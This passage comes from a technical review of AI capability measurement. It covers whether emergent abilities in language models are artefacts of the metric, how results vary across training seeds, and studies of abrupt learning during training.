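Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad trend and worries more about changes in the tests. Around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If these benchmarks favour reasoning models, the index may have exaggerated their progress. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with slopes averaging about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks.

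METR's time horizons might be distorted in a similar way. Their shortest tasks come mostly from one collection and the longer ones from another, and progress seems to speed up around the switch. If so, the agreement between the index and the time horizons would be weaker evidence of acceleration, because both series would have moved to a different kind of test at about the same time. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark, showed no acceleration. Lewis says the evidence that the change of tests explains the speed-up is far from conclusive, since real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

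Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, but they used one for simplicity. They found that the index's scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This shows that the index is useful for prediction, but not that equal distances on it represent equal gains in ability. A distortion shared by the index and the time horizons could also raise the correlation.

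One commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with the criticism. Another pointed out that temperature scales also involve choices, and that scientists and engineers judge a measurement by whether it predicts outcomes they care about. By that standard, Epoch AI's finding that separate trends predict later scores better is useful even if the index has no natural unit. But the finding is about the index, and extending it to capability in general needs separate evidence.

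The objection affects claims about the size of a jump between two index scores more than claims that a skill fell and then recovered. Stretching or compressing a scale can make a rise look faster or slower, but it can't turn a fall into a rise if it keeps the models in the same order. A fall and recovery will therefore appear on any such scale, provided that someone tests the skill while it is down and reports its score separately.

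## Whether sudden abilities come from the choice of metric

A benchmark's scoring rule, like the scale of an index, can distort how a rise in capability looks. Researchers have argued since 2023 over whether this explains the best-known sudden gains in language models. A capability path is a series of scores, so the same model has one path under exact match and another under log-likelihood, and a jump may appear in only one.

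### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that language models have emergent abilities, which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. They gathered examples from five model families and plotted each score against training compute. In each case, scores stayed near random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it.

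On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

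The models compared often differed greatly in size. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports three-digit addition scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The largest increase, from 8% to 80%, is between two models that differ in size by a factor of about 13.

Wei and colleagues knew that the choice of metric could make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Exact match gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so it can hide a series of small gains. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved as small models got larger, even though their scores stayed flat. But they called the metric "at best an incomplete explanation", because sharp rises also appeared on classification tasks.

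### How exact match delays a rise

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about metrics into an argument that they could test. Its first premise is that a model's loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, they used a power law:

loss = (c/N)^a

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and a are positive constants. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability of the correct token is p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly as N grows.

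The second premise is that the test gives credit only when all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting credit is p^L. The table shows the result for ten-token answers.

| Probability of each token being right | Exact match over ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
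| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The slope of p^L is L × p^(L−1). When L is 10, an extra percentage point of per-token accuracy therefore adds about 0.02 points to exact match if p is 0.5, but about 6.3 points if p is 0.95. A family of models could improve steadily and still look incapable until each token was nearly always right.

Small test sets add to the effect. A model that solves one problem in a thousand on average has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, so a rare ability can look absent.

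The power law also limits how sharp the rise can be. Under it, exact match equals e^(−L × loss), so going from 10% to 90% requires the loss to fall by a factor of 22, however long the answer is. On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models without making it steeper. With a = 0.9, a model needs 13 times as many parameters to get ten tokens right as often as a smaller model gets one right, and going from 10% to 90% takes 31 times as many. In this case the metric mainly hides the early progress. If per-token accuracy instead rose in a straight line on the same axis, longer answers would make the exact-match curve steeper.

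Slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026) on the paper illustrate a nearly vertical rise by setting the exponent a to 10. Doubling a model's size would then cut its loss by a factor of about 1,000.

The GPT-3 addition scores roughly fit a gentler curve. The argument implies that minus the natural logarithm of exact match equals L times the loss. This product is 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 for the three models, so the loss falls by a factor of 1.8 between the first two sizes and 11 between the last two. A power law with a = 0.9 predicts factors of 2.0 and 10. Three points are too few to establish a power law, but they can be explained without a sudden change.

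### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved steadily instead. Since the outputs hadn't changed, the difference in shape must come from the metric, although four models are too few to show that a curve is smooth between them.

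They also generated more test questions. With the larger test sets, every model scored above chance even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

Next they surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the typical change between neighbouring models:

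(highest − lowest) / √(median squared change)

The emergence score is negative if the models' highest score comes before their lowest. Five models that score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60 get an emergence score of 60, while five that score 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 get only 4. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Wei compiled by hand appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade.

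This survey is weaker evidence than the arithmetic tests. The emergence score uses the order of the models but not their sizes, so a large gap in size between two models can look like a sharp rise. The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, since common metrics will produce more examples of any pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that many tasks have several metrics, and that emergence didn't appear under the others. They add that some combinations of the roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families would look emergent by chance. They put the number of combinations at around a million, though these figures multiply to 88,000.

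*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* used LaMDA's public outputs to rescore tasks that had shown a sharp rise under the multiple-choice grade metric. The sharp rises disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the model's probabilities.

Finally, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes experiments that deliberately produced sharp rises in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as network size increased. When the metric counted only images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters gave a similar result when a test required several correct answers in a row. These experiments show that a metric can create a sharp rise, but not that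 it created the ones in language models.

Public discussion sometimes went further than the paper, which concludes only that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages and says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested that the work might end worries about unpredictable abilities, while Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought it did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

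### When one mistake leads to another

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo admit that errors on different tokens are not independent, but the formula can hold without independence. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) defines q as the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier steps were right. If q is the same at every step, the chance of completing r steps is exactly q^r. But a partial-credit score does not measure q, because it also counts the tokens that come after the first mistake.

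Those later tokens can be much worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. They also edited the record of earlier answers to vary the share of mistakes, and models were less accurate at the hundredth turn when that share was higher. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem.

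A model might get each step right 95% of the time until its first mistake and 50% of the time afterwards. It would complete ten steps without error 60% of the time. Its average accuracy across those steps would be 86%, and a tester who raised that figure to the tenth power would predict a success rate of 22%.

The metric argument is weaker when errors cluster in the same answers. In the extreme case, where every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match equals per-token accuracy and can't make a rise sharper. The geometric fall in GPT-3's arithmetic scores suggests that treating errors as independent was a fair approximation on those tasks, but it may not be on others.

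### Multiple choice and the wrong answers

A multiple-choice answer has no chain of tokens to get right, so the argument needs a different mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes accuracy as the share of questions on which an underlying score Z passes a threshold τ:

accuracy = P(Z > τ)

Each answer switches abruptly from wrong to right, but a benchmark averages over many questions. If Z is normally distributed across questions with standard deviation σ, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the mean of Z rises by 2.56σ. The rise is sharp only if the questions are about equally hard for the model. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so its answers should switch at different points, and the threshold alone probably doesn't explain a sharp rise there.

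The Brier score can also mislead, because two models that have learned nothing about the questions can get different scores. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Suppose one model always gives option A a probability of 1, and another always gives each of four options 0.25. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the options, the first model averages 1.5 and the second 0.75.

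In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) use this example to challenge the LaMDA result. They calculate that only the largest model did better than chance on the four tasks that had seemed to improve smoothly. This calculation depends on a guess that the 2023 paper divided each Brier score by the number of options.

A smooth rise in the log-likelihood of the correct answer can mislead in a similar way. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the wrong options also became more likely during training, and the right and wrong options separated only towards the end. The model got better at predicting the kind of text that appears in answers before it could tell which answer was correct.

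Schaeffer, who was first author on the 2023 paper, later examined this problem with Schoelkopf and other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they measured how closely the score tracked training compute at each stage of calculating accuracy.

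On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-likelihood of the correct answer. When the probability of the correct answer was divided by the total for all the options, only 40% of questions still had a correlation that high. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

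Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. If a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4, it is right when the other three have 0.2 each and wrong when one of them has 0.6. These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the grade only when one of them is close in probability to the correct answer. So a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option separately.

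In these tests, the Brier score was hardly easier to predict than the probabilities it was built from, even though it is continuous. This qualifies the 2023 paper's advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting.

### Thresholds that survive a continuous metric

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that smoothness on some tasks doesn't prove smoothness on all tasks. On a task that converts phonetic symbols to ordinary spelling, the loss itself had a large kink. Several other BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit also rose sharply at the same model size as the strict ones. Wei also pointed to tasks where scores fall over several model sizes before rising sharply. If per-token accuracy only rises, p^L only rises too, so the metric argument can't explain a fall.

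To look for thresholds during training, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on twelve benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Models of all three sizes began to improve at about the same loss.

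The threshold on the two exam benchmarks remained when accuracy was replaced with the probability of the correct answer, or with a Brier score compared against 0.75. This check was not run on the mathematics problems. Scores were flat before the threshold and climbed gradually after it as the loss fell, so the threshold is a bend in the curve, which doesn't require a jump.

Baherwani and colleagues have stronger evidence of a jump, because the probability of the correct token rose sharply between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints. To investigate the cause, they tested attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens a language model uses to predict the next one. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the rise into the one just before it, and this recovered most of the missing performance. A scoring artefact wouldn't produce this recovery,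 since the researchers changed the network and kept the metric fixed.

Even so, a continuous metric isn't neutral. The table shows a hypothetical model whose log-odds of choosing the right token rise by 2 from each test to the next.

| Log-odds of the right token | Loss in bits | Probability of the right token | Exact match over ten independent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 8.7 | 0.2% | 0% |
| −4 | 5.8 | 2% | 0% |
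| −2 | 3.1 | 12% | 0% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 88% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 98% | 83% |

The loss changes most at the beginning, the probability in the middle and exact match at the end. A researcher who saw only the probabilities could report a burst of learning around the fourth test, even though the model improved at a constant rate by one reasonable measure. Replacing accuracy with a probability therefore removes the cut-off but does not show whether the learning was sudden.

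*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) is less conclusive than its framing suggests. It compared the log-likelihoods of grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentences. For most grammatical rules, the gap between the two widened during the same part of training in which accuracy rose, while the overall loss fell smoothly. This shows that the gains in accuracy were real, but not that they were abrupt, because the gap may have widened gradually over that period.

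*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary. These measures are taken from the same text and are likely to move together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The measures also describe the model's writing and don't test whether it can do a task.

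*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in losses on individual examples and in internal representations. That conclusion seems right, though some of the evidence is stronger than the rest. Du and colleagues found only a bend, and the hidden breakthroughs of Kangaslahti and colleagues were changes in components of the loss. The best support comes from cases where the whole model's predictions changed abruptly, such as Baherwani and colleagues' copying task and the collapses in OLMo3-32B. Zhao and colleagues also found that repeated runs of the same recipe can fall into two separate clusters.

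Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They would instead test whether a simple internal mechanism explains the ability, and whether changing that mechanism changes the behaviour. They say most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way. Passing this test would help explain an ability, but it wouldn't show that a jump had occurred, because a model could acquire the mechanism slowly.

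### Sharp, predictable or important

The dispute often conflates whether a change in a model is sharp, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether it matters in use. These questions can have different answers. In Du and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores rose gradually after the threshold, but no one could have predicted the rise from the flat scores before it.

Wei similarly argues that the curve might look smooth if developers trained models of every possible size, but someone who saw only the flat part still couldn't extrapolate the rise. The Word in Context benchmark supports this. When GPT-3 scored at chance, its developers looked for a fault in its design, but a larger model of the same kind would have been enough to beat chance.

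Once one model has crossed the threshold at a pretraining loss of 2.2, its developer can estimate when a larger model trained on the same data will reach it. But somebody has to find the threshold first, and losses aren't comparable between models with different training text or tokenizers.

Wei wrote that there was no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, but there has been some progress since. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, 2026) ran worked solutions from stronger models through the models they were studying and recorded how well each model predicted the next token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right steps well when given the preceding ones, so this can reveal progress while the final score is still at chance.

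Patel and colleagues used combinations of these measures to rank 18 reasoning models on benchmarks they had kept out of the fitting, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Using loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36. The new measures also forecast a model's later accuracy from early checkpoints, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. The smaller average error is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method can predict when accuracy will rise sharply. Patel and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that only a minority of the formulas relating benchmark scores to scale extrapolate reliably.

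Wei argues that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and an answer of 37 is useless even though it is close. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences. Wei's argument doesn't refute their explanation of the curve's shape, but it shows that a rise created by a metric can still matter. If a customer can use only fully correct answers, a rise from 11% to 60% makes the model more valuable to them, whether or not anything sudden happened inside it.

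A continuous metric can also hide a change of this kind. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently and without correcting its mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues use this formula to show how small gains in accuracy add up on long tasks. If the model must complete the whole task half the time, it can manage about 69 steps with p = 0.99 and about 693 with p = 0.999. Accuracy per step rises by only 0.9 percentage points and the log-likelihood by 0.009, but the model can do tasks ten times as long. On a test with 200 single-step questions, a gain of 0.9 percentage points would be 1.2 standard errors, so the tester might dismiss it as noise.

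Each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in accuracy per step than the last. Going from 8 steps to 16 requires a rise from 91.7% to 95.8%, and going from 64 to 128 requires a rise from 98.9% to 99.5%. Scores on a benchmark of short questions could therefore seem to stall while the model became much more useful. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, because they sometimes correct their mistakes and sometimes make more after an early error. But Sinha and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. All but the smallest of their models were almost perfect on the first step, and the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns.

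A threshold metric can hide a jump as well as create one. If per-token accuracy jumped from 20% to 60% between two checkpoints, exact-match accuracy on ten-token answers would rise from roughly zero to 0.6%, and a 100-question test would probably record no correct answers at either checkpoint. The developer would see a flat score until a later, perhaps gradual, improvement raised it.

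## Differences between runs of the same training recipe

Changing the seed can alter the shape of a curve, as changing the metric can. The seed often sets both the starting weights and the order of the training text. Developers usually train one model at each size, so a chart of score against size can't separate the effect of size from random variation between runs.

### One run at each size

Suppose a model either learns a skill and scores 100%, or doesn't learn it and scores 0%. At one size 30% of runs learn the skill, and at the next size 70% do. The average score over many runs rises from 30% to 70%, but a developer who trains one model at each size will see the score stay at 0%, stay at 100%, jump from 0% to 100%, or fall from 100% to 0%.

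| Smaller model | Larger model | Curve | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Sudden leap | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | Flat, skill absent | 21% |
| 100% | 100% | Flat, skill present | 21% |
| 100% | 0% | Sudden loss | 9% |

None of the curves shows the 40-point rise. About half of developers would report a sudden new ability, and one in eleven would report that the larger model had lost that ability.

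Repeating a run a few times may not show how much the result depends on the seed. Three runs at the smaller size would all give the same result 37% of the time, which could lead the developer to think the seed doesn't matter. With ten runs, that chance falls to 3%, but the estimated success rate still has a standard error of 14 points.

Averaging over runs that learn a skill at different moments can also hide jumps, just as averaging over tasks does.

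### Two clusters of results

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from 200 seeds at each size to see the whole spread of outcomes. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then took a test with 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of networks that could handle the longer sums and another that could not.

As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success while the average rose more smoothly, as expected when results form two clusters. If the share of successful runs in the invented example rose from 45% to 55%, the average score would rise by 10 points, but the most common score would go from 0% to 100%. A single run is more likely to land in the bigger cluster, so a chart with one run per size tends to follow the most common result.

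The second cluster itself appeared suddenly, when the networks reached three layers or a width of two attention heads. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum size for the skill. On a similar counting task, single-layer networks learned the training lengths almost perfectly, but none could count beyond them, however wide the network was. So there is a real size threshold, but it is well below the size at which most runs succeed, and a chart with one run per size will often place the threshold too high.

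On the counting task, the average score also fell as networks got wider, over part of the range. The successful networks kept improving with width, but fewer networks succeeded. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that extra width damaged the skill.

The contrast between seeds with smooth curves and seeds with abrupt ones needs careful interpretation, because the same seed number gives unrelated starting weights at different model sizes. Each seed's curve therefore joins results from separate random draws, and a researcher choosing from hundreds of curves can expect to find both very smooth and very sharp ones. The clusters are better evidence because they include every run.

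The runs also formed two groups on a metric with no cut-off. For each sum, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, then averaged these losses over all the sums. Stretching or squeezing parts of a scale can create or remove a mild second peak, but a gap that contains no runs stays empty on any scale that keeps the runs in order.

### Rebuilding the top of a language model

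Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took models from the open Qwen2.5 family and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights. They then trained the whole network further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 copies for each mix, although their appendix gives 20 for some results with the larger model.

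When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies of the 500-million-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. When the share was above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better.

Random guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so the lower cluster scored below chance. Those copies had failed to relearn how to give a valid multiple-choice answer. The split therefore mostly reflects whether a copy relearned the answer format, although the better copies also recovered some knowledge.

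The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with log-likelihood. They checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution. A single-peaked distribution would produce a departure at least this large less than once in a thousand tries (p < 0.001). Log-likelihood also revealed clusters that accuracy had hidden among the weakest copies. The distribution of ordinary training loss had one smooth peak and did not show the split.

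With the same 10% mix, copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around 25% or better. The larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the model's size.

All the copies of a model kept the same lower layers from a single pretraining run, so the experiment shows that chance differences in retraining the upper layers can determine whether a skill returns. It can't show when a skill first appears in pretraining, or how much complete runs would differ. Complete runs might differ more, because their lower layers would differ too, or less, because this retraining was short and made the MMLU questions compete with news text.

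A third experiment avoided this problem by training small models from scratch, with 80 seeds per setting. The models learned to turn statements into questions, for example changing "The boy who can't swim can run" to "Can the boy who can't swim run?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule and a simpler wrong one, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. The test used sentences for which the two rules produce different questions.

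Three-layer models scored around 70%, in a single cluster. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. Larger models are therefore not always more alike across runs. The average over seeds wasn't always smooth. It jumped from near zero to about 80% when sentences that favour the correct rule reached 10% of the relevant training data.

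### What this does to the dispute over metrics

The clusters stayed separate under a continuous measure, which is evidence that sudden abilities don't come only from all-or-nothing scoring.

These results are also evidence against abilities appearing at a particular model size. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, could end up in different clusters, and some small networks had skills that some larger ones lacked.

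Both sides are partly right. The chance that a run will learn a skill often changes gradually with model size, as those who expect smooth progress would predict, and a developer with enough runs could estimate it. But a developer who can afford only one run couldn't predict whether it will learn the skill, even if they knew that 70% of runs do.

### When a skill arrives during training

Two clusters of finished models don't show how quickly the successful ones learned, because a run could climb slowly from the lower cluster to the upper one. Baherwani and colleagues studied the speed of learning directly in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters.

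The sudden rises seen when models learned to continue a repeated sequence also appeared on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people was receiving something. Neighbouring checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so each rise took at most 0.7% of the run. The timing again depended on the seed, and some of the smaller models did not learn all of the skills.

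The researchers used a binary search to find when a model gained a skill. They first checked that the finished model gave the right answer, then tested the checkpoint halfway through the list, moving earlier if its answer was right and later if it was wrong. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it assumes that a model never loses a skill it has gained.

Suppose a model has a skill from the 40th checkpoint to the 60th, loses it, and regains it for good at the 100th. The search tests the 77th, finds a wrong answer and then tests only later checkpoints, so it reports the 100th. If the model never regained the skill, the method would record that it had never learned it. Baherwani and colleagues say they checked that the assumption that skills persist once learned held for their tasks. That assumption would be unsafe for skills like OLMo3-32B's sums, which disappeared and came back.

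Each test also used a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task changed from wrong to right at different training steps, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually. The researchers suspect that a model learns the method all at once but learns to apply it to different prompts at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the attention heads that mattered for one copying prompt overlapped with those for another about 4.7 times as much as expected by chance.

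### Learning where to look

Baherwani and colleagues traced these rises to attention heads by transplanting the patterns of 16 heads into the preceding checkpoint. A head's pattern is the set of weights it gives to earlier tokens. They chose the 16 by transplanting each head's pattern on its own and keeping the heads that raised the probability of the right answer most.

No single head produced the gain that the 16 recovered together. In the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that should be copied, and the model needed both. The researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the recovery shows that new attention patterns were nearly enough to produce the skill, though other parts of the model may also have changed.

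Artificial tasks provide a stricter test, because the correct pattern is known in advance. In one task, each output bit depended on eight of 16 input bits. A small network made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Longer inputs lengthened the initial plateau, unless the researchers nudged the network's attention in the same way.

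*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) gives a theory of why such learning starts slowly and ends suddenly. Attending to the right token helps a network little until its other weights can use the information, and those weights can learn little until the network attends to that token. Progress in each part speeds up the other. As a rough illustration, suppose the strength of the combined mechanism starts at 0.1% and doubles every 1,000 steps. It is only 1.6% after 4,000 steps but reaches full strength at about 10,000, with half the gain in the last 1,000.

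This would also help explain why seeds differ in timing. A run that happened to start at 0.2% would finish 1,000 steps sooner, and one that started at 0.025% would finish 2,000 steps later. All three runs would look equally incapable for most of that time.

Some attention heads, however, appear at similar times across runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared at around step 1,000 in every seed, slightly earlier in larger models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of their arrival time was between about 2% and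 16% of the number of steps, depending on the training settings.

Both kinds of head are useful in almost any text, so every run trains them constantly. Skills that are useful less often in ordinary text may depend more on luck, which would reconcile these findings with the widely varying times at which runs learned Baherwani and colleagues' copying task. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation across many skills.

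The average time at which runs learn a skill can mislead when some runs never learn it. If 40% of runs learn it before training ends, the median time among those runs is when only 20% of all runs had learned it. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) makes this point about its own tiny models, which learned to recall which value belonged to which name. Across 24 seeds, the variance in success rates was nine times what it would have been if every seed had the same chance of success, so some seeds apparently had a consistently better chance than others.

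### Stable averages, different models

Most of the seeds that Baherwani and colleagues used came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which reached the much less worrying conclusion that benchmark accuracy was largely stable across seeds. The project added 45 new runs to five existing Pythia runs. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both had 410 million parameters, and the loss in both had spiked during training.

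Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, two seeds with that kappa would choose the same option about 62% of the time. Models with the same overall score can therefore succeed and fail on different questions, and their particular skills can differ greatly even when the average is stable.

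Larger models show similar stability on broad benchmarks. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation between seeds, averaged over training, was 0.2 points on HellaSwag and 0.8 on ARC Challenge. When Yamaguchi and colleagues trained three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, the benchmark average varied by only 0.5 points, though the grammar score varied by 1.6. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports larger swings in accuracy, of 2% to 4%, at 1.3 billion parameters.

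A developer with only one run can estimate this ordinary variation from the run's late checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty models with a billion parameters each, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied most between these runs also varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. But late checkpoints won't reveal a second cluster, because a run that failed to learn a skill will probably still lack it at every one of them.

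Some differences appear only after further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distances between them. The final losses were all within 5% of one another. They then trained the models on a new task, calculating angles between lines joining cities, using examples entirely within the Americas or entirely outside them.

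On new examples of the same kind, the typical model scored 89%. When the cities came from both regions, scores ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Pretraining loss was little help in identifying those 15, since only two of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss. The scores tail off gradually, so they are evidence of large hidden differences between models more than of two clusters. Pythia models trained with ten different seeds also differed after further training on two-step questions about invented people, scoring from 30% to 54% at 410 million parameters.

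Further training can itself introduce chance differences between runs. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes runs that either worked or collapsed when a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from another model's outputs. The study used only about 700 training examples and three to six seeds per method, so it shows that both outcomes occur but not how often. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between repeated training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

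### Leading models are rarely trained twice

Cost is the main obstacle to repeating runs. *Pythia* (2023) trained one copy of each model because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeats are still uncommon, and that two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters used a single run per method. Its experiments used three seeds for most settings up to 3.1 billion parameters. In one setting at 1.3 billion, one of the three runs diverged, so whether training works at all can depend on the seed.

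The leading models are far larger than any of these, and there are reasons to expect both more and less variation between their runs. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned a given skill more reliably. If that pattern holds, any run of a leading model should acquire the skills well within its reach. But the skills that matter most in a new model are often ones its predecessor lacked or barely had. In the addition experiments, results varied most between seeds at sizes where a skill had become possible but not yet reliable. If the same is true of leading models, their newest abilities could vary by chance between runs even when scores on familiar benchmarks barely change.

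Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results extend to larger models and harder skills. The experiments of Madaan and colleagues show how hard it is to find out. They stopped training their ten 7-billion-parameter models at 210 billion tokens, when MMLU scores were still near chance, which was too early to compare how the skill emerged across seeds. They then trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and a continuous metric. With only one run, they couldn't tell whether a run with another seed would have jumped at the same point, much later, or not at all.

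## What tests of closely spaced checkpoints have found

Researchers who can't afford to repeat a training run can still follow one run closely by testing many of its checkpoints. Some of these studies have found abilities that form within a small part of training, and some that disappear and later return. Other studies, often of the same models, have found slow, steady learning.

### Copying and grammar

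Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 language models through training, with dozens of checkpoints for each. They measured how well a model uses earlier text by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. The gap opened abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed constant. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

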